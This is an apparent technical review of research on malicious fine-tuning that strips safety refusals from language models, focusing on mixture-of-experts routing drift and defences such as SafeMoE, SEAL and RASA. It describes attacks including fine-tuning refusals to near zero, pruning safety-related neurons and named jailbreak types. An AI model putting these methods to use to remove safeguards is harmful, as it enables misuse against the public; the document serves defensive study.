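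An initial stage of reinforcement learning rewarded OpenAI's model for complying with unsafe requests. After a little tuning, this brought refusals close to 0% and preserved the model's scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's extensive safety training therefore gave no lasting protection against an attacker with the resources to do this.

Wallace and colleagues then trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared these versions mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability.

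- In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the rest. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model with access to a web browser.
- In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and the model stayed below o3. In simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as poor use of time and tools, that more training in cybersecurity didn't fix.

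These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the risk, because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other models in the same way. But the study may underestimate what gpt-oss could do, because a real attacker might have better data or tools. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to what is already available. A series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release adding much.

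A study like this applies only to the model it tests, so a developer would have to repeat it for a more capable one. Few developers seem to run such studies. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release tests of malicious fine-tuning.

The study also shows that fine-tuning can remove refusals from a large mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, gpt-oss-120b, without much loss of ability. The evidence on the safeguards themselves comes from dense models, including all 21 in TamperBench and those used to test Booster, pretraining filters and gradient sealing. Filtering seems most likely to work equally well on an MoE model because it changes the data rather than how the model processes it. The other methods depend on how embeddings, activations or gradients respond to training, so their results, good or bad, may not carry over.

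## Why dense-model defences lose strength on mixture-of-experts models

Kim and colleagues found that four dense-model defences, when tested on mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, often left much of the damage from harmful fine-tuning in place. They attribute this to the router.

1. An aligned MoE model refuses harmful requests because its router sends them to particular experts.
2. Fine-tuning changes how the router treats those requests.
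3. The change in routing makes the model comply.
4. Defences designed for dense models do not prevent the change.

The evidence for these claims varies a lot in quality. Even if all four are true, they don't establish that the same defences would have done better on a comparable dense model.

### Measuring the change in routing

For a harmful request $x$, safety routing drift is the KL divergence between the routing weights $p$ of the aligned model and the routing weights $q$ of the fine-tuned model:

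$$d(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of routed experts in the layer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them for each token. Fine-tuning changes the routing weights on a harmful request from (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3).

| Expert | Aligned model | Fine-tuned model | Contribution to drift |
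|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.659 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) = 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = −0.110 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = −0.110 |

The contributions add up to 0.44 nats. The aligned model processed the request with experts 1 and 2, whereas the fine-tuned model uses experts 3 and 4.

Expert 1 dominates the total because the formula weights each expert by how much the aligned model used it. This makes sense if the concern is losing experts that the aligned model relied on. But the formula covers every expert in the layer, including those unrelated to refusal. It also doesn't measure whether the selection changed. If the weights went from (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15), the drift would be 0.08 nats, but the same two experts would run. If they went from (0.30, 0.26, 0.25, 0.19) to (0.30, 0.25, 0.26, 0.19), the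 drift would be 0.0004 nats, but expert 3 would replace expert 2.

Kim and colleagues measured drift at the last token of each harmful request in JailbreakBench, when the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. Their measurement doesn't cover the routing of any of the many tokens in the answer.

### Evidence for safety-critical experts

Kim and colleagues rely on two earlier studies for the claim that refusals depend on particular experts. Both found that changing which experts run can weaken refusals without changing any parameters. One of them, *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (2026), covered six models. Some of its interventions raised safety by up to 20%, and others lowered it by up to 41%.

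The changes in both directions are informative because damage to the network would more naturally explain a loss of safety than a gain. Interfering with heavily used parts of any network may damage it, and a damaged model could lose its refusals along with other abilities. However, a damaged model could also appear safer if a judge labels its nonsense as safe.

*MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that safety is concentrated in a few experts. It reports that routing is more rigid and more uneven on safety data than on general data. This is weaker evidence, because it shows only which experts the router uses. Requests about weapons, fraud and malware share subjects and vocabulary, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's experts specialise by subject and vocabulary. A router that sorted text purely by subject would also send many harmful requests to a small group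 of experts.

The same problem affects how Kim and colleagues identify safety-critical experts. They select the experts with the highest routing weights on harmful requests. Those experts may produce the refusals, or they may handle the subjects common in harmful requests.

The studies that intervened on routing therefore provide the better support. They make it likely that the choice of experts affects whether a model refuses, but they don't show that the router detects harmful intent or that some experts only produce refusals.

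### How fine-tuning changes the routing

In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained only attention adapters, which had about 1 million parameters in OLMoE. An expert's score could therefore change only if the hidden state that the router reads had changed. If $v_i$ is the router's vector for expert $i$ and fine-tuning moves the hidden state by $\Delta x$, the score changes by

$$\Delta r_i = v_i \cdot \Delta x$$

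Routing drift in these experiments therefore resulted from drift in the hidden states. Hidden states drift in dense models too, and Huang, Hu and Liu designed Vaccine to make refusals withstand it. Routing drift may be mainly a symptom, because fine-tuning could change the hidden states in ways that both weaken refusals and alter the routing.

Kim and colleagues tracked drift in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite over about 500 training steps. Drift grew both on harmless Alpaca data and on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples. They report more drift with the harmful mixture.

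In OLMoE, the upper layers drifted much more than the lower ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because language models typically distinguish harmful from harmless text only after their middle layers. A simpler possible explanation is that each layer's adapter changes the hidden state and these changes can accumulate, so routers in upper layers receive a state that more adapters have altered.

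Measuring drift on harmless requests would help distinguish between these explanations. If harmless requests drifted just as much in the upper layers, the effect would have little to do with safety. Kim and colleagues report drift only for harmful requests.

The drift they measured was also very small. In OLMoE it was no more than about 0.001 nats, and in the other two models it stayed below 0.003, well over a hundred times less than in the worked example. For small changes, drift is approximately

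$$d \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \left(\frac{q_i - p_i}{p_i}\right)^2$$

which is half the weighted average of the squared proportional changes. A drift of 0.001 nats therefore corresponds to a typical change of about 4.5% in each routing weight. For example, a weight of 0.1000 would become about 0.0955 or 0.1045.

Changes of this size can swap two experts whose scores are nearly tied. This may happen fairly often in OLMoE, where the router picks 8 of 64 experts. But such changes would rarely displace the highest-weighted experts, which Kim and colleagues treat as safety-critical.

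The averages for individual layers of OLMoE were also no higher than about 0.0025 nats. These averages could include large shifts on a handful of requests, but such shifts couldn't explain why the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 62 of the 100 requests.

This reasoning assumes that the plotted values follow the published definition, which sums over all the experts. If they were averages over OLMoE's 64 experts instead, the true drift would be about 0.06 nats, and much larger changes in routing would be plausible. Counting how often fine-tuning changed the selected experts would be more informative than the divergence alone.

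### Whether the change in routing causes harmful answers

Kim and colleagues calculated the correlation between drift and the harmfulness score over the course of each training run.

| Model | Harmless data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These correlations are very high, but they are weak evidence that drift causes harm. Each one compares checkpoints from a single run (the reported p-values imply about 11). Drift and harm both tend to rise as training continues, so they would be strongly correlated even if drift did not cause harm.

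For example, suppose the harmfulness score at five checkpoints is 0, 20, 40, 55 and 60, while the quality of the model's summaries improves by 0, 6, 12, 15 and 17 points. The correlation is 0.998, but better summaries don't make a model harmful. The very small p-values that Kim and colleagues report are unreliable, because the test assumes independent measurements and successive checkpoints of one run are not independent.

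A stronger test changes only the routing. In *SafeMoE*, the ICLR 2026 version of their work, Kim, Song and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the original aligned model's routing weights and measured harmfulness again at points throughout a 500-step run. Harmfulness was lower with the original routing.

This is the most direct evidence that routing drift contributes to the damage. But the conference slides show the result only as a plot, without a number for the size of the reduction, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from drift. If restoring the routing lowered a harmfulness score from 60 to 10, for example, drift would account for most of the damage, but a drop to only 45 would mean that most of it came from something else.

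SafeMoE is a defence that penalises drift during fine-tuning. In OLMoE, Kim and colleagues found that drift and harmfulness both fell after they first applied the penalty, about 150 steps into the run. Penalising drift in only the upper half of the layers protected the model about as well as penalising it in every layer. The penalty also worked in a run that updated all the parameters, including those inside the experts.

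These results fit the claim that drift causes harm, but they have another possible explanation. When the routers are frozen, training can reduce drift only by changing the routers' inputs, the hidden states. These also go to the experts and, through them, affect later layers. The penalty might therefore protect refusals by stabilising the hidden states in general, with more stable routing as a by-product. The restoration test is less open to this explanation because it doesn't retrain the model.

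Safety training can also change the routing. *RASA* (2026) reports that, in preliminary experiments on MoE models, ordinary safety training could make responses to attacks less harmful without correcting some unsafe experts. It could do this by strengthening experts that were already safe or by biasing the router towards cautious choices.

These experiments concern safety training rather than harmful fine-tuning, but they have two implications. First, how much a model's refusals depend on routing may be partly due to how its developer trained it, so two models with the same architecture could differ greatly. Second, if safety training took the shortcut, the model may still contain experts that produce unsafe answers, and later fine-tuning would only need to bring them back into use. This would only partly explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly on MoE models, because it works quickly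 on dense models too.

### Whether routing follows topic or harmfulness

Research from May 2026 found that routing in aligned MoE models largely follows the topic of a request, and that a model's safety can change while its routing changes little.

Much of the evidence is compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings, although this result seems to contradict them. The restoration test indicates that a change in routing can affect whether a model gives a harmful answer, but it doesn't imply that refusals fail only when the routing changes.

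A router that follows topic might send "How does a locksmith open a locked car?" and "How can I steal a locked car?" to much the same experts. The model would then have to distinguish the questions using the hidden states, the computation inside those experts, or later layers. After fine-tuning, a refusal could fail because the second question reaches different experts, or because the same experts receive a different hidden state or process it differently. Routing drift measures only changes in which experts the router tends to select.

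The evidence fits less well with the idea that the router recognises harmful requests and sends them to experts that specialise in refusing. Kim and colleagues describe routing in roughly this way. If routing mostly follows topic, a safety-critical expert may be one that handles subjects on which the model often needs to refuse. Such an expert would probably also do a good deal of harmless work, such as answering ordinary questions about chemistry or computer security.

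Shared experts are another reason to doubt that routing drift fully explains the weakened refusals. Qwen1.5-MoE has four shared experts in each MoE layer, DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two, and OLMoE has none. Routing drift can't switch shared experts off, yet fine-tuning badly weakened refusals in all three models. Routing may still play a large role, since the refusals may depend on routed experts. But fine-tuning could also have changed the hidden states that the shared experts receive.

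A model with low routing drift can still be unsafe. Preserving the original routing may prevent one type of failure but not others, so evaluating a defence still requires measuring harmfulness directly.

### Why dense-model defences leave the drift in place

Kim and colleagues tested four defences (SafeInstr, SaLoRA, Antidote and SafeDelta) on OLMoE by fine-tuning it to summarise dialogues and measuring the drift in each layer. None adequately reduced the drift in the upper layers. This supports their claim that dense-model defences don't prevent drift, though the layer-by-layer comparison covers only one model and one task.

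It also complicates the rest of their argument. On this model and task, SafeDelta lowered the harmfulness score from 62 to 13. If substantial drift remained, the model regained most of its refusals without regaining its original routing, so routing can be only part of the reason the refusals failed. The correlation between drift and harmfulness across all the defences would be a more useful check than following both through a single run, but Kim and colleagues don't report it.

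They also argue that SaLoRA, Antidote and SafeDelta perform poorly because these defences assume that all parameters are always active, whereas the active parameters in an MoE model change from token to token.

A repair method usually estimates which weights matter from a sample of requests. If the sample never activates a particular expert, the method has no information about that expert's weights. This would be a serious concern if fine-tuning had changed the experts, because a harmful change in an unsampled expert could survive the repair and take effect when a different request activated it.

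But in the main experiments the adapters were only in the attention matrices, which process every token, so all the changes that SaLoRA had to constrain or SafeDelta had to adjust were in parameters that are always active. The explanation therefore doesn't account for why those two defences lost strength. It might apply better to Antidote, if Antidote also pruned weights inside the experts.

A more plausible explanation is that these methods don't account for the router's hard cut-off. In a dense model, undoing part of a small change to the weights usually undoes a similar share of its effect. In an MoE model, the effect can depend on whether the repair is large enough to make the router select the original expert again.

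The toy router described earlier, which selects two of four experts, illustrates this. Fine-tuning moved the hidden state from (1, 2) to (0.6, 2), so the router selected expert 1 instead of expert 4. Suppose a defence undoes part of that movement.

| Share of the movement undone | Hidden state | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 4 | Selected alongside expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0.60, 2) | 0.70 | 0.60 | expert 1 |
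| 10% | (0.64, 2) | 0.68 | 0.64 | expert 1 |
| 25% | (0.70, 2) | 0.65 | 0.70 | expert 4 |
| 100% | (1.00, 2) | 0.50 | 1.00 | expert 4 |

The right expert is selected again once about 17% of the movement is undone, so undoing 10% is too little and undoing 25% is enough. A method that treated the selected experts as fixed when estimating the benefit of a repair would miss this switch. It might stop at 10% because further repair seemed to add little safety.

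The size of the jump depends on the routing weight of the expert that changes. In this example, experts 1 and 4 each have a weight of about 0.165 at the point where they switch, so the output changes by about 0.165 times the difference between their outputs. The jump would often be smaller in a model such as OLMoE, which runs eight experts per token and gives the last of them a relatively low weight. It could be larger in Llama 4 Scout, which runs only one routed expert per token, although its shared expert would still run.

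This mechanism follows from how routers work, but Kim and colleagues' experiments don't measure how much it affects any of the four defences. It also applies less clearly to SafeInstr, which only adds refusals to the training data. Training on those refusals can correct the hidden states and the routing together, at least for requests similar to the safety examples.

Sun and colleagues raise a different concern, about safety training before release. They argue that conventional alignment adapts all parameters uniformly, ignoring the experts' different roles, and that this can overwrite an expert's knowledge of its own field with generic safety patterns. An alignment-stage defence designed for dense models, such as Booster or TAR, might therefore reduce an MoE model's task utility more than the dense results suggest. Kim and colleagues' comparison can't confirm this, because it includes no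 alignment-stage defences.

### The missing dense control

Kim and colleagues tested eight models, all of them mixtures of experts. Four defences performed poorly on several of these models, but without a dense model for comparison, the results don't show that the architecture was the reason. The defences might have performed just as poorly on dense models under the same attack, so the claim that they transfer poorly from dense models to mixtures of experts is only partly supported.

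Results from separate papers give a rough idea of what a control might show. Yi and colleagues tested SafeInstr on Gemma-3-4B, a dense model, and Kim and colleagues tested it on three MoE models. The table gives the share of the undefended model's harmfulness score that SafeInstr removed.

| Model | Architecture | Harmful examples in the data | Reduction in harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | dense | 100 of 1,000 | 67% |
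| Gemma-3-4B | dense | 250 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | MoE | 500 of 5,500 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MoE | 500 of 5,500 | 64% |
| OLMoE | MoE | 500 of 5,500 | 26% |

SafeInstr did about as well on two of the MoE models as it did on the dense model with a similar share of harmful data. It did much worse on OLMoE, but this may be because the data had few safety examples relative to harmful ones. SafeInstr added only 2% to OLMoE's training time, which suggests that Kim and colleagues used one or two hundred safety examples against 500 harmful ones. Yi and colleagues used 100 safety examples on the dense model, and SafeInstr's benefit there also fell, to 30%, when harmful examples outnumbered safety examples by 2.5 to 1.

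This comparison can't settle the question, because the papers used different tasks, judges and amounts of data. If Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite received the same number of refusals as OLMoE, their results also suggest that too few refusals can't be OLMoE's only problem. But the figures give no clear sign that SafeInstr is generally weaker on MoE models.

There is even less to compare for SaLoRA, because its designers reported no results against harmful data on dense models.

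How badly the defences appear to transfer also depends on how much utility they are allowed to lose. Within Kim and colleagues' limit of about one point, Antidote scored 40 for harmfulness on OLMoE. At the next setting they tried, it scored 18, but the loss exceeded the limit by about 0.2 points on the summarisation metric. A developer who could accept that loss would judge Antidote more effective on this model.

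A proper control would use dense and MoE models that are as similar as possible. A model family that includes both, such as Qwen3, is a convenient starting point. An MoE model has far fewer active parameters than total parameters, so no single dense model is a perfect match. The test should therefore include one dense model close to the MoE model's active parameter count and another close to its total. Researchers can also get a closer match by building an MoE model from a dense checkpoint.

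1. Give the models the same safety training and check that they refuse the same test requests about equally often.
2. Fine-tune them on the same harmful mixture, with adapters only in the attention matrices, which both architectures have.
3. Choose the learning rate separately for each model, so that each learns the task well.
4. Apply each defence with the same number of safety examples, the same amount of tuning and the same limit on lost utility.
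5. Repeat the runs and compare how much of the harmfulness each defence removes on each model.

If the defences removed less on the MoE models than on dense models, the researchers could restore the original routing in the defended models and test them again. This would point to routing drift if the gap largely disappeared, while another difference between the models would be more likely if most of the gap remained.

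## Defences designed for mixture-of-experts models

If harmful fine-tuning weakens refusals partly by changing which experts process a request, a defence can hold the routing in place or make refusals depend less on it. Kim and colleagues' SafeMoE holds the routing in place during fine-tuning. SEAL, RASA and MESA train selected experts before anyone fine-tunes the model, and RASA and MESA also adjust the router.

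| Defence | Who can apply it | Part of the published weights | Published tests against harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMoE | whoever runs the fine-tuning | no | yes |
| SEAL and SEAL++ | a developer before release, or a company before it offers fine-tuning | yes | yes |
| RASA | the same | yes | no, only against prompts |
| MESA | the same | yes | no, only against jailbreaks, disabled experts and manipulated routing |

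The names SafeMoE and SEAL also belong to unrelated methods. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the name SafeMoE for a system that adds a router and several LoRA adapters to a dense model, Mistral-7B. They train the adapters on harmful text and the router on safe, informative answers, so that the model gives useful replies instead of flat refusals. An earlier SEAL, from 2025, is a data filter that scores a customer's training examples by their effect on safety and removes the harmful ones.

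### How SafeMoE works

SafeMoE needs a copy of the aligned model and a set of harmful requests, but it doesn't need refusals or other answers to those requests because it compares routing rather than text. Kim and colleagues used 100 requests from the data published with SafeInstr and measured harmfulness on different ones.

1. Run the aligned model on the 100 requests and store the router's scores for the last token of each request, in every MoE layer.
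2. Fine-tune the model on the customer's data as usual.
3. At set intervals, go through the 100 requests in batches. For each batch, measure how far the current routing has moved from the stored routing, and update the weights to reduce the difference.
4. Return to the customer's data, and repeat until the run ends.

Let $r_l(x; w)$ be the router's scores in layer $l$ for the last token of request $x$, $w_0$ the aligned model's weights and $w$ the current weights. Step 3 minimises

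$$L_{\text{reg}}(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,l}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r_l(x; w_0)}{\tau}\right) \Big\Vert\; \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r_l(x; w)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

With the temperature $\tau$ set to 1, this is safety routing drift averaged over the requests and layers.

Using only the last token keeps the number of stored scores small, at 100 × 16 × 64 = 102,400 for OLMoE. But the penalty doesn't constrain the routing of the answer's tokens, so it offers less protection against a model that starts to refuse and then complies.

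Kim and colleagues apply the penalty once per epoch (one full pass through the customer's data). Adding it to every training step would have meant processing harmful requests at each step too. Their main experiments used 5,500 examples in batches of 32 for three epochs, which comes to 516 ordinary steps and three rounds of correction with the penalty. If the harmful requests also came in batches of 32, each round took four steps, for a total of 12 extra steps. That is 2.3% of the ordinary number, which is consistent with the 2.1% increase in training time that they measured.

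The same schedule corrects the routing much more often when the dataset is small. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their five larger models on only 500 examples, or 16 steps per epoch, so four correction steps would have followed every 16 ordinary ones. This may partly explain SafeMoE's results on those models. With 50,000 examples, more than 1,500 steps would pass between rounds. Kim and colleagues didn't vary the interval in their sensitivity tests, so a company with a large dataset should test shorter ones.

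The timing of the last round probably matters too. If steps count from 1, the third round falls at the end of the run, so no later training can undo it. A company that stops a run early should finish with a correction round.

### What the temperature changes

The temperature divides the router's scores before the softmax. A value below 1 exaggerates the differences between experts, and a value above 1 reduces them. In the earlier example of drift, fine-tuning changed the routing weights from (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3). A temperature of 0.5 has the effect of squaring each weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

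- aligned model: (0.36, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01) / 0.42 = (0.857, 0.095, 0.024, 0.024)
- fine-tuned model: (0.04, 0.04, 0.09, 0.09) / 0.26 = (0.154, 0.154, 0.346, 0.346)

The penalty rises from 0.44 to 1.30 nats, but lowering the temperature doesn't increase every penalty by the same factor. The table shows three possible changes from the same starting weights.

| Weights after fine-tuning | Effect on expert 1 | Penalty, $\tau$ = 1 | Penalty, $\tau$ = 0.5 | Penalty, $\tau$ = 0.1 |
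|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | loses first place | 0.44 | 1.30 | 4.76 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15) | weaker, but still first | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | stronger | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0001 |

Kim and colleagues explain that a low temperature concentrates the penalty on the top-ranked experts. At a temperature of 0.1, the penalty is large if the top expert loses its place and almost zero if that expert gains weight. This may help explain why SafeMoE made the top-ranked experts more active than they were in the aligned model. A very low temperature also has a drawback in a model such as OLMoE, which runs eight experts per token, because the penalty then does little to constrain the lower-ranked of the eight.

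For each model and task, Kim and colleagues chose the smallest temperature between 0.1 and 1.3 that kept the loss of task accuracy within 1%. Finding that value can take several fine-tuning runs, which the 2% overhead doesn't include. They criticise alignment-stage defences partly because those defences need separate tuning for each task, but SafeMoE has a milder form of the same problem. The problem may be small enough to ignore, because temperature made almost no difference to OLMoE's accuracy on the summarisation task. A service could perhaps use one low temperature for every task.

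### Ablations on layers, requests and training method

Kim and colleagues varied several parts of the method, always with OLMoE and the summarisation task.

- **Layers:** Penalising drift only in the top four of the 16 layers worked much better than penalising it only in lower layers.
- **Temperature:** Lower temperatures greatly reduced harmfulness.
- **Number of requests:** More harmful requests gave more protection, and the extra training time grew roughly in proportion.
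- **Share of harmful data:** As this share rose, harmfulness climbed steeply without a defence and much less with SafeMoE.
- **Full fine-tuning:** When training updated every parameter, the harmfulness score was 2 with SafeMoE and 58 without it. Summaries were no worse, and training took 2.3% longer.

The result for layers fits the finding that drift is largest near the top of the model, but the top layers might be the best place for the penalty even if refusals didn't especially depend on routing there. Changes from the lower adapters carry upwards, so a penalty on the top layers can correct adapters throughout the model, while a penalty on the bottom layers can't correct the adapters above them.

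Using more requests looks like the easiest improvement for a company, since it requires no new answers and little extra time. However, all these results come from a model without shared experts, and the best settings could differ in a model that has them.

Like other fine-tuning-stage defences, SafeMoE does not protect a model once its weights are released. Even if the model was fine-tuned with SafeMoE, the penalty is not part of its weights and does not affect later training.

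### SEAL and SEAL++: training the shared experts

In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) place the defence in the shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. They first looked for neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. In each of four models, these neurons were less dense in the shared experts than in the routed ones, with shared-to-routed ratios from 0.63 to 0.89. The argument for training shared experts is therefore that they always run, not that they hold an unusually high concentration of safety-related neurons.

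SEAL attaches LoRA adapters of rank 64 to the three weight matrices in each shared expert and freezes the rest of the model. The adapters have 20 to 36 million parameters, at most 0.25% of the total. Meng and colleagues train them on 41,251 harmful or sensitive requests, each with a safer and a less safe response, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a request $x$ with safe response $y_s$ and unsafe response $y_u$, DPO minimises

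$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_u \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of a response with the adapters, $\pi_0$ is the probability without them, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the two probabilities are equal, so the expression in brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the safe response by 10 and lowers that of the unsafe one by 20, the expression in brackets becomes 30 and the loss falls to −log σ(3), or about 0.05.

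SEAL++ adds a penalty on changes to the neurons that already respond to harmful content. The aim is to build new safety behaviour without overwriting what is there. If an adapter's product $BA$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the second column belongs to a protected neuron, the penalty is 0.3² + (−0.1)² = 0.10. The first column adds nothing. Meng and colleagues multiply the average penalty by 0.1 and add it to the DPO loss. Their paper describes the protected part as a set of individual neurons in one place and as a 32-dimensional subspace in another, so anyone who wants to reproduce SEAL++ should check the published code.

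### SEAL under malicious fine-tuning

To test SEAL, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful examples for three epochs. They then had GPT-5-nano label the responses as refusals, compliance or unclear. The table gives the percentage labelled as compliance, first for direct harmful requests before the attack and then after it. (The two measurements may not use the same requests.)

| Model | Undefended | SEAL | SEAL++ |
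|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 86.9 | 15.6 → 74.3 | 13.1 → 72.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 94.1 | 8.5 → 86.5 | 9.9 → 87.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 77.8 | 2.4 → 48.9 | 1.8 → 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 53.2 | 1.1 → 47.1 | 1.7 → 33.8 |

After the attack, every model was less compliant with either version than with no defence. The better version reduced compliance by 8 points on DeepSeekMoE and 29 on GLM. But the attack still removed most of the refusals that SEAL had added. On DeepSeekMoE, SEAL had cut compliance from 61.3% to 8.5%, and fine-tuning raised it to 86.5%.

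The extra penalty in SEAL++ had no consistent effect. It improved results by 13 points on Qwen3.5 but worsened them by 10 on GLM. Meng and colleagues report only one figure for each condition, so chance in training could explain some of these differences.

The attack was also a fairly mild test of a defence that is supposed to protect published weights. It used one learning rate and one training length, whereas TamperBench searches 40 combinations. Its data may also have given the defence an advantage, because overlapping groups of researchers compiled the safety dataset and BeaverTails, the source of the attack examples.

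Meng and colleagues also combined fine-tuning with pruning, in which the attacker sets neurons associated with safety to zero. They emphasise a case in which SEAL++ cut compliance on Qwen1.5-MoE from 94.1% to 44.7% when the attacker pruned both shared and routed experts. An attacker wouldn't choose that option, because pruning only the routed experts produced 82.7% compliance on the same defended model. The next table shows results for the most effective of four options: fine-tuning alone, or fine-tuning with pruning of the shared experts, the routed experts or both.

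| Model | Undefended | SEAL | SEAL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94.1 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 94.1 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.8 | 48.9 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78.4 | 77.4 | 68.8 |

On this measure, SEAL's benefit on Qwen3.5 shrinks to one point. The defence also made that model more vulnerable to an attack that prunes its routed experts without any fine-tuning. After pruning, the undefended model complied with 5.9% of direct harmful requests, compared with 13.2% with SEAL and 15.3% with SEAL++. Meng and colleagues suggest that most of Qwen3.5's safety behaviour lies in its routed experts, and that its shared expert is too small to compensate. The shared expert has an inner width of 512, compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE.

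SEAL reduced general ability only slightly. The average over five tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness fell by at most 1.4 points in either version. None of the tests measures over-refusal, an obvious risk of training on 41,251 safety examples.

### Combining SEAL with other defences, and where it applies

Meng and colleagues report that combining SEAL with a router-level defence reduced the attack success rate to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router-level defence alone. For this experiment, they trained Qwen1.5-MoE's shared experts together with its three most safety-related routed experts, rather than using a defence such as SafeMoE. Training only the routed experts gave a rate of 25.9%, and training only the shared experts gave 16.6%. They tested the model with harmful prompts and pruning, but not with malicious fine-tuning.

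The combination was also less useful against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Without pruning, 61.8% of jailbreaks succeeded against the combined version and 56.5% against SEAL++ alone. Meng and colleagues leave tests with real router-level defences to future work. Because SEAL and SafeMoE act at different stages, a company could in principle apply SEAL first and SafeMoE during each customer's fine-tuning job, but no published result shows how much this would help.

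The same experiment supports the choice of shared experts. With roughly equal numbers of trainable parameters, training shared experts reduced compliance with harmful requests from 27.5% to 13.1%, compared with 22.2% for routed experts. Training routed experts with four to five times as many trainable parameters reduced compliance only to 18.8%.

SEAL requires shared experts, so it can't protect OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B or Mixtral. It could in principle apply to Llama 4, Kimi K2, Gemma 4 26B-A4B and recent DeepSeek models, which all have shared experts.

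As with circuit breakers, a developer must merge SEAL's adapters into the weights and publish only the merged model. Meng and colleagues offer ready-made adapters for models whose original weights are already public. These can help an organisation that wants a safer starting point, but they don't hinder an attacker, who can download the original weights instead. Even if a new model is published only with SEAL, the tests suggest that a few hundred harmful examples would remove most of the benefit.

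### RASA: repairing experts, then the router

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RASA, a defence designed to stop attackers who can write prompts but can't change the weights. The paper uses "safety-critical experts" to mean experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often, and which therefore need repair, whereas Kim and colleagues use the term for experts on which refusals appear to depend.

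1. Pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers.
2. For each expert, subtract the share of refused requests that activate it from the share of successful jailbreaks that do. An expert that runs on 70% of the jailbreaks and 20% of the refused requests scores 0.5.
3. Select the experts with the highest scores, freeze the router and all the other experts, and train the selected ones to refuse the jailbreaks.
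4. Freeze all the experts and train the router to treat the jailbreaks more like the refused requests.
5. Repeat for three rounds.

Step 4 minimises the average of $D_{\text{KL}}(\bar{p}_l \Vert \bar{q}_l)$ over the layers, where $\bar{p}_l$ is the average routing in layer $l$ on refused requests and $\bar{q}_l$ is the average on jailbreaks. SafeMoE uses a similar formula to compare two versions of the model on the same request, whereas RASA compares two versions of a request in the same model. Because RASA matches only averages, the loss can be 0 even when the routing of each request is reversed. For example, if two refused requests have routing weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and their jailbreak versions have (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), both averages are (0.5, 0.5).

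Ordinary safety training can reroute jailbreaks instead of repairing experts, so Step 3 freezes the router to prevent this. Liang and colleagues tested for such rerouting on OLMoE by forcing trained models to use the original model's routing on jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless.

| Type of jailbreak | Ordinary safety training | The same, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
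|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

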